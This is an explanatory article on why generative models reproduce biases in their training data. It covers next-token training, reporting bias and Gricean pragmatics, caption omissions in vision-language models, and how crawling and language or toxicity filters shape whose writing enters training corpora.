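# Why generative models reproduce the biases of their training data

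## How generative models learn from human examples, and what bias means

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures or other material after training on a very large number of examples, most of which people made. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, write text, and Midjourney draws pictures. Training rewards a model for resembling its examples, so it learns the patterns in them, including spelling, grammar and facts, but also stereotypes, slants and gaps. Researchers have been measuring those stereotypes for about a decade, mostly in language models, and their results differ. When writing about people in a job, some models include a far larger share of men than the real workforce does, and others a far larger share of women.

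A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual method for making the list of tokens starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in the text, until the list is long enough (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023, *Language Models*). A common word such as "the" becomes one token, and a rare word becomes several.

Training then consists of predicting the next token. Take the sentence "The plumber washed his hands." After "The", many words could follow, and the model gives every token on its list some probability. After "The plumber", verbs become more likely. After "The plumber washed", the model might give "his" 55%, "the" 25% and "her" 3% (the numbers are invented). The next word in the document is "his", so the training procedure slightly changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions,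 to make "his" a little more probable in similar positions. It then does the same for "hands" and the full stop, treating them no differently from the pronoun. Many small adjustments teach the model English grammar, and over many sentences about plumbers they also teach it to expect plumbers to be men. Nobody has to label anything because, as Serrano and colleagues point out, every word in a text already comes with the words before it. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

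Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining, and they call the writing they use for it the training text, or corpus. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it receives the way similar texts continue. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over texts, built to match the distribution of texts in a real language as closely as possible. By that definition, a model that reproduces how often people pair "nurse" with "she" is performing well.

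Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples of instructions and replies. They also ask people which of several replies they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and train the first model to produce replies that the second scores highly. Some post-training instead rewards success at a task, such as writing code that passes its tests. Nearly every model the public uses has been through this stage, so a test of an assistant measures the combined effect of pretraining and post-training.

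Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, often the words that accompanied a picture on a web page. In a diffusion model, a common design, developers add random noise to a training picture and train the model to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a user's caption, and remove noise step by step until a picture remains. A caption such as "a plumber at work" doesn't specify the plumber's sex, age or skin colour, so the model fills in these details from patterns in training pictures that had similar captions.

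### The world, the text and the output

Arguments about biased models often run together quantities that can come apart. Suppose a country employs 1,000 glasswardens, an invented trade whose members inspect greenhouse roofs, and 400 of them are women. The *world frequency* of women in the trade, meaning how often something is the case in reality, is 40%. Now count the passages in the training text that reveal a glasswarden's sex. Perhaps only 20% concern a woman, because newspapers interview the owners of firms and the owners are mostly men. That is the *text frequency*. Finally, ask a model for a thousand stories about a glasswarden and count the women in them, which gives the *output frequency*. The output could come out in several ways (all figures are invented percentages of women):

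| What the model did | World | Text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the skew in the text | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enlarged it | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Cancelled it | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Reversed it | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Added a skew to accurate text | 40 | 40 | 15 |

Researchers call it amplification when the output is more lopsided than the text the model learned from, as it is at 8%. A cancelled skew is harder to detect. The text misrepresented the trade, but something later pushed the output the other way by the same amount, so comparing the output only with the world reveals nothing wrong.

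Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so they often compare only its output with the world. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), researchers prompted Midjourney with only the names of 67 occupations, and it drew a woman for 11 of them. Women are 47.1% of employed Americans, but that figure is a poor benchmark because men are the majority in most jobs on the list. A generator that always drew the majority sex for each job could therefore draw women for well under half of them. Of the 11 occupations, seven employ mostly women in the United States, one (newscaster) employs mostly men, and three had no published figure. Researchers would have to count the men and women in Midjourney's captioned training pictures to determine whether it reproduced their proportions or exaggerated them.

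Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, come closer to tracing one skew from online data to a model's output. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but women look younger online. Among celebrities on the film database IMDb, whose true ages are on record, the women pictured were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. The team then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. Those with female names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had about eleven months' less experience. This age skew matches the direction of the one online and does not appear in the census, which is good evidence that the model did not get it from the facts of the labour market. The smaller gap in the résumés does not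 show that the model reduced the skew, because GPT-4o mini's training text is different from film stars' photographs, and nobody has measured the age gap in that text.

### Biased compared with what

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) deliberately defines bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. Calling a model biased therefore means little without specifying the standard. Danks and London complained that some people use the word as a plain description and others as a reproach, which confuses debates about what to do. For generative models, the standards that matter most are the state of the world, the opinions of some population, and a norm of fair treatment.

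Models can depart from real-world statistics in directions that surprise people. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared fictional workers from four models with US labour statistics in 41 occupations. On average, the models underrepresented White workers by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. They also reproduced a familiar stereotype, inflating the Hispanic share of housekeepers by about 48 points.

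In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person with a given job, 75 times for each of 106 jobs, and inferred the character's gender from the name. The character was a woman in at least 80% of the stories for 35 jobs, and a man in at least 80% for only 5. The models wrote more women than either labour statistics or people's ratings of how male each job seems would predict. But when the team ranked the jobs from most female to most male, the order in all ten models matched the ratings more closely than the statistics. The difference was small for some models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the statistics, where 1 means an identical order. The statistics also combine some jobs that the ratings separate, such as writers and authors, which may explain part of the difference. Chen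 and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the overrepresentation of women, because the much older GPT-2 XL put men in 82% of its stories, but the old and new models also differ in many other ways.

A model can also be compared with a population's opinions, though those opinions may be factually wrong. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same question to five general-purpose models, whose answers closely followed the local survey, with an average correlation of 0.81. But when asked to write film scripts, podcasts and the like about a person doing the job or task, the same models departed from local opinion. Averaged over the 22 roles, the male share was 44% in the direct answers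 and 66% in the scripts. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%. The exact percentages depend on an assumption about how to convert survey answers such as "most often done by men" into a share, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

That survey measured who *does* the cooking, not who ought to. Norms of fair treatment concern how people ought to act, so an accurate guess can still violate them. Resnik gives the example of American nurses, who are statistically likely to wear blue at work and a dress on formal occasions. Guessing that someone in blue hospital clothes is a nurse harms nobody. But assuming at a party that the woman in a dress is more likely to be the nurse than the man in a suit is unacceptable in many settings, even though the statistics support it.

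A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat groups alike when it should distinguish between them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) mention the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced, which put even representation ahead of historical accuracy. They also note that the US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that always treats the sexes alike will get the law wrong. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assumed groups should always receive the same treatment. More than half measured associations, such as which jobs a model gives to men and to women, without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, which makes a bad score hard to interpret.

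Making a model less biased by one standard can make it more biased by another. When Kazemi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to include "diverse and balanced representation across genders", the correlation between its scripts and the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the goal. A model that follows the survey repeats patterns that the population may be trying to change, but balancing every cast imposes the developers' values. Kazemi and colleagues leave the choice of goal to deployers, policymakers and the communities affected, which seems right because no measurement could settle it.

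### The first measurements in word vectors

Linguists had long known that large collections of text contain cultural stereotypes. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) drew wide attention in machine learning by comparing such stereotypes with findings from psychology. The paper studied word vectors, a simpler technology than today's models. Each vector was a list of 300 numbers summarising which other words tend to appear near a given word, so words that appear in similar contexts had similar vectors. Other researchers had already computed these vectors from 840 billion tokens of web text.

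The human side of the comparison was the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced speed with the similarity of vectors. For a word *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant ones, they computed

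$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

where the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. A positive result means that the word sits nearer to the pleasant words. They then took the average of this score for flowers, subtracted the average for insects, and divided by the standard deviation across all the flower and insect words. The result, an effect size that cannot exceed 2, was 1.50. The original human study had found 1.35.

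They repeated the exercise for seven more findings from the psychological literature and reproduced every one. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Across 50 American occupations, how strongly an occupation's vector leaned towards female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation, according to government statistics. Vectors from a single body of text had therefore captured both an accurate fact about employment and a racial prejudice, and nothing in the numbers distinguished the two. In *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a Princeton CITP post for general readers, Narayanan made the distinction himself, describing some of these biases as prejudices,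 some as facts about the world, and some as harmless.

The same post contains the stronger claim that "bias is meaning". The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that being male is not part of what "doctor" means, however often the two go together. Bryson answered that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use. Another commenter worried that a text *ranting* about the link between men and programming would probably strengthen that link in the vectors. That seems likely, because the method uses only which words appear together, regardless of the writer's opinion of the link.

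How much the results reveal about human minds is less certain. In the first draft of the study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) warned that web text does not represent any single population or show how people differ from one another. In the published study, they added that its effect sizes are not comparable with the human ones, because its "subjects" are words. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) cited a correlation of 0.26 between the predictions of this kind of test and the attitudes observed in existing association tests. The vectors got the direction of an attitude right in every case that Caliskan and colleagues tried, but they seem to be a much weaker guide to its strength.

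In the 2017 study, compressing the word counts into 300 numbers made the associations much easier to detect than they were in the raw counts. The compression may only have reduced noise, or it may have begun to exaggerate the associations. A modern assistant puts many more steps between writer and reader. Someone has a reason to write a sentence, a company collects it and decides whether to keep it, training fits a model to it along with trillions of other tokens, post-training changes the model, and a sampling rule picks the words that appear. Which of these steps copy a skew, and which enlarge, reduce or reverse it?

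## What people choose to write, and why text misrepresents the world

People usually write to tell somebody something, and they leave out most of what that person already knows. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), used such counts to question whether claims that appear more often in text are more likely to be true, as researchers who built programs to collect general knowledge from text commonly assumed. They used the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how things are in the world and how often people write about them.

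Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" to the count for breathing still leaves murder well ahead. People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They mentioned somebody's eyes 18 million times and somebody's spleen 47,000 times, though nearly everyone has both. For transport accidents, Gordon and Van Durme could set the text beside official American figures for 2006. The last column divides one by the other:

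| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because the web pages also discussed crashes in other years and countries, but those extra crashes could hardly explain why a plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

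A skewed selection of facts can mislead a program even when every fact is true. Cyc was a long-running project to give a computer common sense, largely by entering facts by hand. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in its database were famous.

### Why speakers leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme traced much of this to a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in a 1975 essay that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. He described these expectations as maxims: speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be as informative as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity), be relevant (Relation), and be brief, clear and orderly (Manner). Listeners who assume that a speaker follows the maxims can infer much that the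 speaker never says.

The Rational Speech Act model turns this idea into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the probability that a speaker who wants to convey a state of the world *s* will choose the utterance *u*:

$$P(u\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big)$$

*L(s | u)* is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally assigns to *s* after hearing *u*. *C(u)* is a penalty on the utterance, such as for the effort of saying it. α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the better options. At zero the choice is random, and at high values the speaker nearly always picks the best one. A false utterance makes *L* zero, so the speaker never chooses it, which corresponds to Quality. A more informative utterance raises *L*, which corresponds to Quantity, and the penalty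 represents Manner.

Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that the listener knows this. Saying "banana" carries no penalty, adding the colour carries a penalty of 1, and α is 3. If the banana is yellow, the bare word leaves the listener 90% sure of the colour, so its weight in the formula is 0.9³, or 0.729. "Yellow banana" makes the listener certain but carries the penalty, so its weight is e⁻³, or about 0.050. The speaker therefore mentions yellow about 6% of the time, which is 0.050/(0.729 + 0.050). If the banana is green, the bare word has a weight of only 0.1³, or 0.001, so the speaker mentions the colour about 98% of the time.

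| Colour | Share of bananas | How often the speaker names the colour | Share of all remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 90% | 6% | 5.8% "yellow banana" |
| Green | 10% | 98% | 9.8% "green banana" |

The other 84% of remarks just say "banana". Among those that name a colour, 63% say green, so a program that counted colour words would conclude that most bananas are green. Real books are more lopsided than this. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found "green banana" 332% more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, or about 4.3 times as often. (Green bananas are also a cooking ingredient, which may inflate the count.)

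The skew in the example comes entirely from what the listener already knows. If the listener had thought yellow and green equally likely, the speaker would have named the colour about 28% of the time, whichever it was, and the text would have kept the true ratio of nine to one. Picture books for toddlers, and other writing for people who lack the relevant knowledge, should therefore be less distorted. Gordon and Van Durme likewise expected reporting bias to vary by genre.

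In *When redundancy is useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) had 61 pairs of people play an online game in which one player described one of three pictured foods for the other. The foods came in usual, less usual and strange colours, including yellow, brown and blue bananas. The more typical the object looked, the less often speakers mentioned its colour. Some called a yellow banana just "banana" even when another banana was in view, though they always gave the colour of a blue one in that situation.

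But people also say more than they need to, such as "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do. Degen and colleagues explain this by letting words fit objects to different degrees. "Banana" is a poor fit for a blue banana, so adding the colour helps the listener identify it. The version of their model that best matched the data had no penalty for extra words. The banana example therefore gets the direction of the effect right, but its penalty for using an adjective may not be why people leave adjectives out.

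The same reasoning applies to descriptions of people. If readers expect a plumber to be a man, a writer has some reason to put "female plumber" and almost none to put "male plumber", so counting adjectives would overstate the share of women in the trade. "He" and "she" take no extra effort to write and usually reveal a person's sex even when it is what readers would expect, so counts of pronouns should depend more on which plumbers people write about. A language model learns from both the adjectives and the pronouns.

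### Motives other than informing

People also write for reasons other than informing a listener. Scontras and colleagues describe versions of the model in which the speaker also cares about being polite. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review versions that use inference about a speaker's goals to explain irony and exaggeration. In principle, the formula can include a term for anything else the writer hopes to gain.

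Writers also want to be interesting, which Gordon and Van Durme treat as a social motive separate from Grice's maxims. People don't report a fact just because it is rare. A scratch on someone's left bicep is less common than a pregnancy, but few people would report it. Reports of a forest fire give the number of people killed and homes destroyed, but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. Fiction and celebrity news favor interesting events even more because their purpose is to entertain.

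Status also affects what people choose to write. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" appears over six times as often as "lost the race". Neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" are also much rarer than reports of winning, so embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. Scientists similarly publish mainly their successes, which Barriere (2024), in *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them*, counts as a form of reporting bias.

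Anger affects whether people write. Imagine that 950 of a restaurant's customers leave satisfied and 50 leave furious. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second post a review, the restaurant gets 19 positive reviews and 20 angry ones. Even if every review is honest, a reader would get a badly wrong idea of a typical evening there.

Persuasion is harder to correct for. Someone campaigning against an ethnic group can report only the crimes its members commit, without writing a false sentence. Others repeat falsehoods, and Gordon and Van Durme point out that repeatedly reading that Barack Obama was born in Kenya doesn't make it a reliable fact. Unlike a speaker who says "banana" and trusts the listener to fill in the colour correctly, a propagandist wants the reader to fill in the gaps wrongly. Politeness falls between the two, since people who know the convention can discount a host's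 praise for a guest's awful singing. Phrase counts can't show how much of the skew in ordinary text comes from each of these motives.

### Early language models and the typical banana

A model that only counted phrases would inherit all of this, but language models might do better because they combine evidence from many contexts. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested three early language models by having them complete phrases such as "The person is …", and compared the results with American statistics on how often people do various things. The models' estimates were more accurate than web counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate for others, such as breathing. The models also exaggerated rare events, especially death. After "The person", BERT, one of the three, assigned a probability of 11% to "died"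 and another 11% to "dies". BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

Overall, the models' estimates were further from reality than the web counts were, though RoBERTa's were only slightly worse. Shwartz and Choi called this amplification, but their evidence is only suggestive, because the counts came from different text than each model was trained on.

Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with the predictions of several text-only models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the predictions scored about 63 when compared with phrase counts from Google Books and about 42 when compared with the crowdworkers' answers. For objects with one typical colour, the best model named that colour 43% of the time, no better than picking the colour in the most common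 phrase from the books. Models trained on pictures as well as text did better. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

Results from larger models soon weakened that conclusion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to much bigger text-only models, with five worked examples in the prompt. On objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 scored 82% and the largest version of Google's PaLM 81%, compared with 44% for the phrase counts. As models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgements and stopped moving closer to the counts.

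Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Their counts covered only colour words next to an object's name, so a large model may have remembered longer passages that state the usual colour outright. It may also have learned that "most bananas" calls for a different answer from "this banana". Either way, the information was somewhere in the text, and the larger models could use it.

### What captions leave out of pictures

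Vision-language models, which process both images and text, learn largely from captions, and people who write captions have no reason to describe everything in view. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone captioning a photograph of a crowd at a sports ground, who is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind the field.

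From Grice's maxims and related work in linguistics, they predicted that people would tend to omit four kinds of information:

- **Spatial relations.** "A cat and a dog" is more natural than "a cat left of a dog", which gives one animal undue prominence and raises the question of whose left is meant.
- **Time.** Nobody adds to a picture of a boy throwing a ball that the ball will come down afterwards.
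- **Number.** "A group of cats" is easier to write than "six cats", and readers seldom care about the difference.
- **Negation.** A caption for a picture of a cat and a dog doesn't mention that there are no parrots.

They then searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures, for words that express each kind of information. They read 100 matches for each kind and discarded false ones such as "jeans under $25". They estimated that 0.1% of captions contained a real spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. The spatial search covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so it would have missed a caption with "beside". But 0.1% of two billion is still around two million captions, which gives a model many examples of even the rarest kinds.

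To test what models had learned, Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks. Models had to say how two household objects were placed (412 pictures), count between two and ten objects (507), choose the attribute that an object lacked (800), and decide whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event (200). Human experts got everything right. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

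| | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26 | 60 | 13 | 59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62 | 49 | 28 | 75 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88 | 84 | 41 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 91 | 22 | 95 |
| OpenAI o1 | 98 | 88 | 65 | 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 88 | 49 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 92 | 42 | 84 |

Models trained on open data were 54 points behind people on average, but the gap varied widely. Molmo 7B-D was only 27 points behind, while several versions of OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches a picture, did worst. OpenCLIP's negation score is below chance because it ignores the word "not". It gives a picture of a red apple a higher score with the caption "an apple that is not red" than with "an apple that is not blue", since "red" matches the picture.

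The closed models did far better, and most of their remaining errors involved negation. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't reflect the best current systems. Outsiders can't tell why they did better, because the developers keep the training data private. Scale may have helped, or the developers may have paid people to write the kinds of description that captions lack.

Kamath and colleagues argue that scale alone won't solve the problem. They tested 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and amount of training. More computing power made no difference to spatial relations or time and very little to negation, where the error rate stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. This is good evidence about OpenCLIP, but it may not apply to models that write captions. OpenCLIP is trained to pick the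 right caption for a picture from a batch, which it can usually do from the main objects, without using words like "left of". A model trained to write the caption has to produce those words too. When LLaVA-1.5 grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, its spatial score rose from 38% to 62%, though its other scores barely changed.

Their evidence about other languages is weaker. A small OpenCLIP model whose training data included translated foreign captions scored lower on three of the four tests, and they infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things. But a model's low score is a very indirect measure of what people write in other languages.

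The best evidence that captions reflect their writers' purposes comes from changing the request. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets, and the fourth explicitly asked for all four kinds of information. The table gives the number of captions out of 100 that contained each kind:

| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
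|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (a general description) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (asks for counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| All four kinds requested | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People could easily supply the missing information when asked for it, but asking for longer captions didn't have the same effect. With a 50-word minimum, people roughly doubled their use of spatial relations and counts but still used no negation and didn't mention time.

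Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to build a full training set this way, so they ran a smaller test on counting. They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions collected with their own instructions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data, with 7% counting, raised it only to 50.7%. The gain is modest, and the counting examples came from an existing dataset rather than new captions, but the result suggests the missing data was part of the problem.

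### When a model can undo the skew

More text of the same kind can't always correct the error. In the banana example, 9.8% of remarks say "green banana", 5.8% say "yellow banana" and the rest say only "banana". People would produce the three phrases in the same proportions in a world where 63% of bananas are green and the colour is mentioned about 16% of the time, whatever it is. A model trained only on these remarks couldn't distinguish the two worlds, even if it had a trillion remarks.

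Someone who knew how speakers choose their words could tell the difference. Scontras and colleagues describe a listener who reasons backwards from the utterance to the situation that probably led the speaker to choose it. In the first world, that listener would be over 99% sure that a banana called just "banana" was yellow. Researchers disagree about whether language models represent a writer's purpose in this way, but the models can also learn from writers who state that bananas turn yellow as they ripen.

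Gordon and Van Durme collected several kinds of indirect evidence. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep at least daily, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes often hurt people. Early models made poor use of such clues. When Shwartz and Choi added sentences about defied expectations to a test of cause and effect, four of the five models did worse, partly because they gave too little weight to "not". The success of larger models with colours suggests that models get better at combining scattered clues as they grow.

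General facts are the easiest to recover from indirect evidence, because thousands of writers touch on them from different angles. But no other document will record whether the cup was to the left of the book in a particular holiday photograph. A model has to get that from the picture, and it needs enough captions that use "left of" correctly to learn what the phrase means. Persuasive writing poses a different problem, because if most of what people write about a group comes from its enemies, the indirect evidence may be as slanted as the direct claims.

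Even if a model learns how common things really are, its writing may not match those proportions, as the male-heavy scripts in the study by Kazemi and colleagues showed. A model could learn that most bananas are yellow and still write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", as people do.

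## Whose writing enters the training data

Reporting bias affects what each writer puts on the page. Before a model can learn from that page, someone has to publish it, a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) has to find it, and the developer's filters have to let it through. Modest differences at each step multiply. Suppose two regions have the same population (all figures are invented):

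| Step | Pages from region A | Pages from region B |
|---|---|---|
| People publish pages | 1,000 | 500 |
| A crawler copies 60% and 50% | 600 | 250 |
| A language filter keeps 95% and 80% | 570 | 200 |
| A quality filter keeps 30% and 20% | 171 | 40 |

Region A ends up with 4.3 times as many pages, although no step favoured it by more than two to one.

### Speech and the written record

Most language never gets written down. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer point out that language models have very little access to unscripted conversation, which makes up the vast majority of speech. Dialogue from films and television is a poor substitute, because it is scripted and police dramas fill about a quarter of prime-time television. At least one startup offers to pay people for recordings of their phone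 calls, but doing this at scale would badly invade people's privacy.

Cicero wrote 10% of all the Latin that survives, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". Per word, he therefore used it 21 times as often as all the other surviving authors combined (70/10 against 30/90). Adding his works to theirs triples the word's overall frequency. A model trained on surviving Latin would learn the tripled frequency and could not determine from the texts how often Romans mentioned the republic in conversation.

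The written record also distorts tone. People are more vicious online than face to face, and a quarrel on a forum stays there for years, while the phone call that ended it leaves no trace. Schneier and Palmer worry that models are therefore trained on people at their cruellest. They argue from historical parallels and don't measure any model, so their case is stronger on what the training text lacks than on how that affects the output.

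### Wikipedia, books and news

A fairly small group of people writes the sources that developers have valued most. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, which has over 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports more than 600,000 active users, 45% of whom work on the English edition. An active user is an account holder who made at least one edit in the previous 30 days.

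The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, surveys the site's editors. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) quotes results in which 80% of editors worldwide identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, with more than one answer allowed. In the United States, women were 16–18% of editors. An earlier Wiki Education post, *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023), reports that 1.1% of American editors identify as Black, compared with 11.6% of the population. Wiki Education recruits new editors to close these gaps, so it has an interest in publicising them, but the figures come from the Foundation's survey.

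The number of Wikipedia articles in a language is a poor guide to how many people write in it. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has few active users, but it is second in size only to the English one because a Swedish linguist's program generated articles for it.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) reviewed who writes the other standard sources. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are US presidents, two are major figures in Christianity, and one is Queen Victoria. Books3, a large collection of pirated e-books, leans towards American and British authors, especially of romance, mystery and children's books. OpenWebText, a public copy of the data behind GPT-2, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and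 59% were aged 18 to 29. One percent of the web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most.

Governments also affect what people can publish and read, by scripting news and by blocking sites. Mainland China has blocked Wikipedia since April 2019.

### What the crawler collects

Developers who need a large volume of text use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies part of the web and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive has 2.16 billion pages.

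English is the most common language online, though estimates of its share vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), which accounts for sites that publish in several languages, puts English at 22% of the pages on the million most visited sites.

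Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, lists 122 languages that are each the main language of less than 0.1% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. In an archive of two billion pages, Gujarati would have roughly 250,000, or one for every 260 speakers. The total of 1.7 billion speakers is much less certain than these shares, because the report gives sourced speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages.

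Common Crawl has tried to improve its coverage by asking volunteers for web addresses in languages other than English. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, counted over 4,700 addresses from 67 people. Each address can lead the crawler to more pages, but the effort is small compared with two billion pages.

Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, and limits how many pages it requests from any one server. Common Crawl therefore warns that its archives tend to under-represent highly ranked domains. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, published an analysis of the April 2026 archive in which sites that host blogs and other writing by users topped the list of domains.

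Much of the text in Common Crawl is commercial. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page, and used that page to work out who had made each site. Three-quarters belonged to organisations, and common topics included furniture, insurance, property and cleaning services. The crawl also contains privacy policies, pornography and hate speech, which helps explain why developers don't train on the raw archive. Newspapers and encyclopedias can fairly be called "elite" sources, but a model trained on everything in Common Crawl would also learn to imitate salespeople and trolls.

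### Language filters

A developer who wants an English model starts by discarding pages in other languages, using a program that scores how English a page looks. Lucy and colleagues tested four of these programs and six quality filters by checking which pages a developer would lose by discarding the lowest-scoring ones. All the pages had already passed a basic check for English.

One of the programs, CLD2, would have removed pages from eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from northern Europe. Sometimes it mistook English for another language because the text contained many local names and products. In other cases the page mixed languages or printed the same text in English and Chinese. Many of the East Asian sites advertised equipment, a topic that scored badly everywhere, but Asian pages still got the lowest scores of any continent when the researchers controlled for topic.

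### Toxicity filters

Developers also try to remove abuse and pornography. The crudest method is to reject any sentence or page that contains a word on a list. Another method is to use a toxicity classifier, a program that has learned from examples labelled by people and scores how offensive each passage seems.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested five toxicity filters, including a word list and a classifier, on text from Common Crawl that mentioned people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The word list, published by the picture agency Shutterstock and used by Google to build the C4 text collection, removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. The classifier, from the open Dolma collection, removed 0.3% and 0.9%. All five filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men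 from the same background, apart from one tie.

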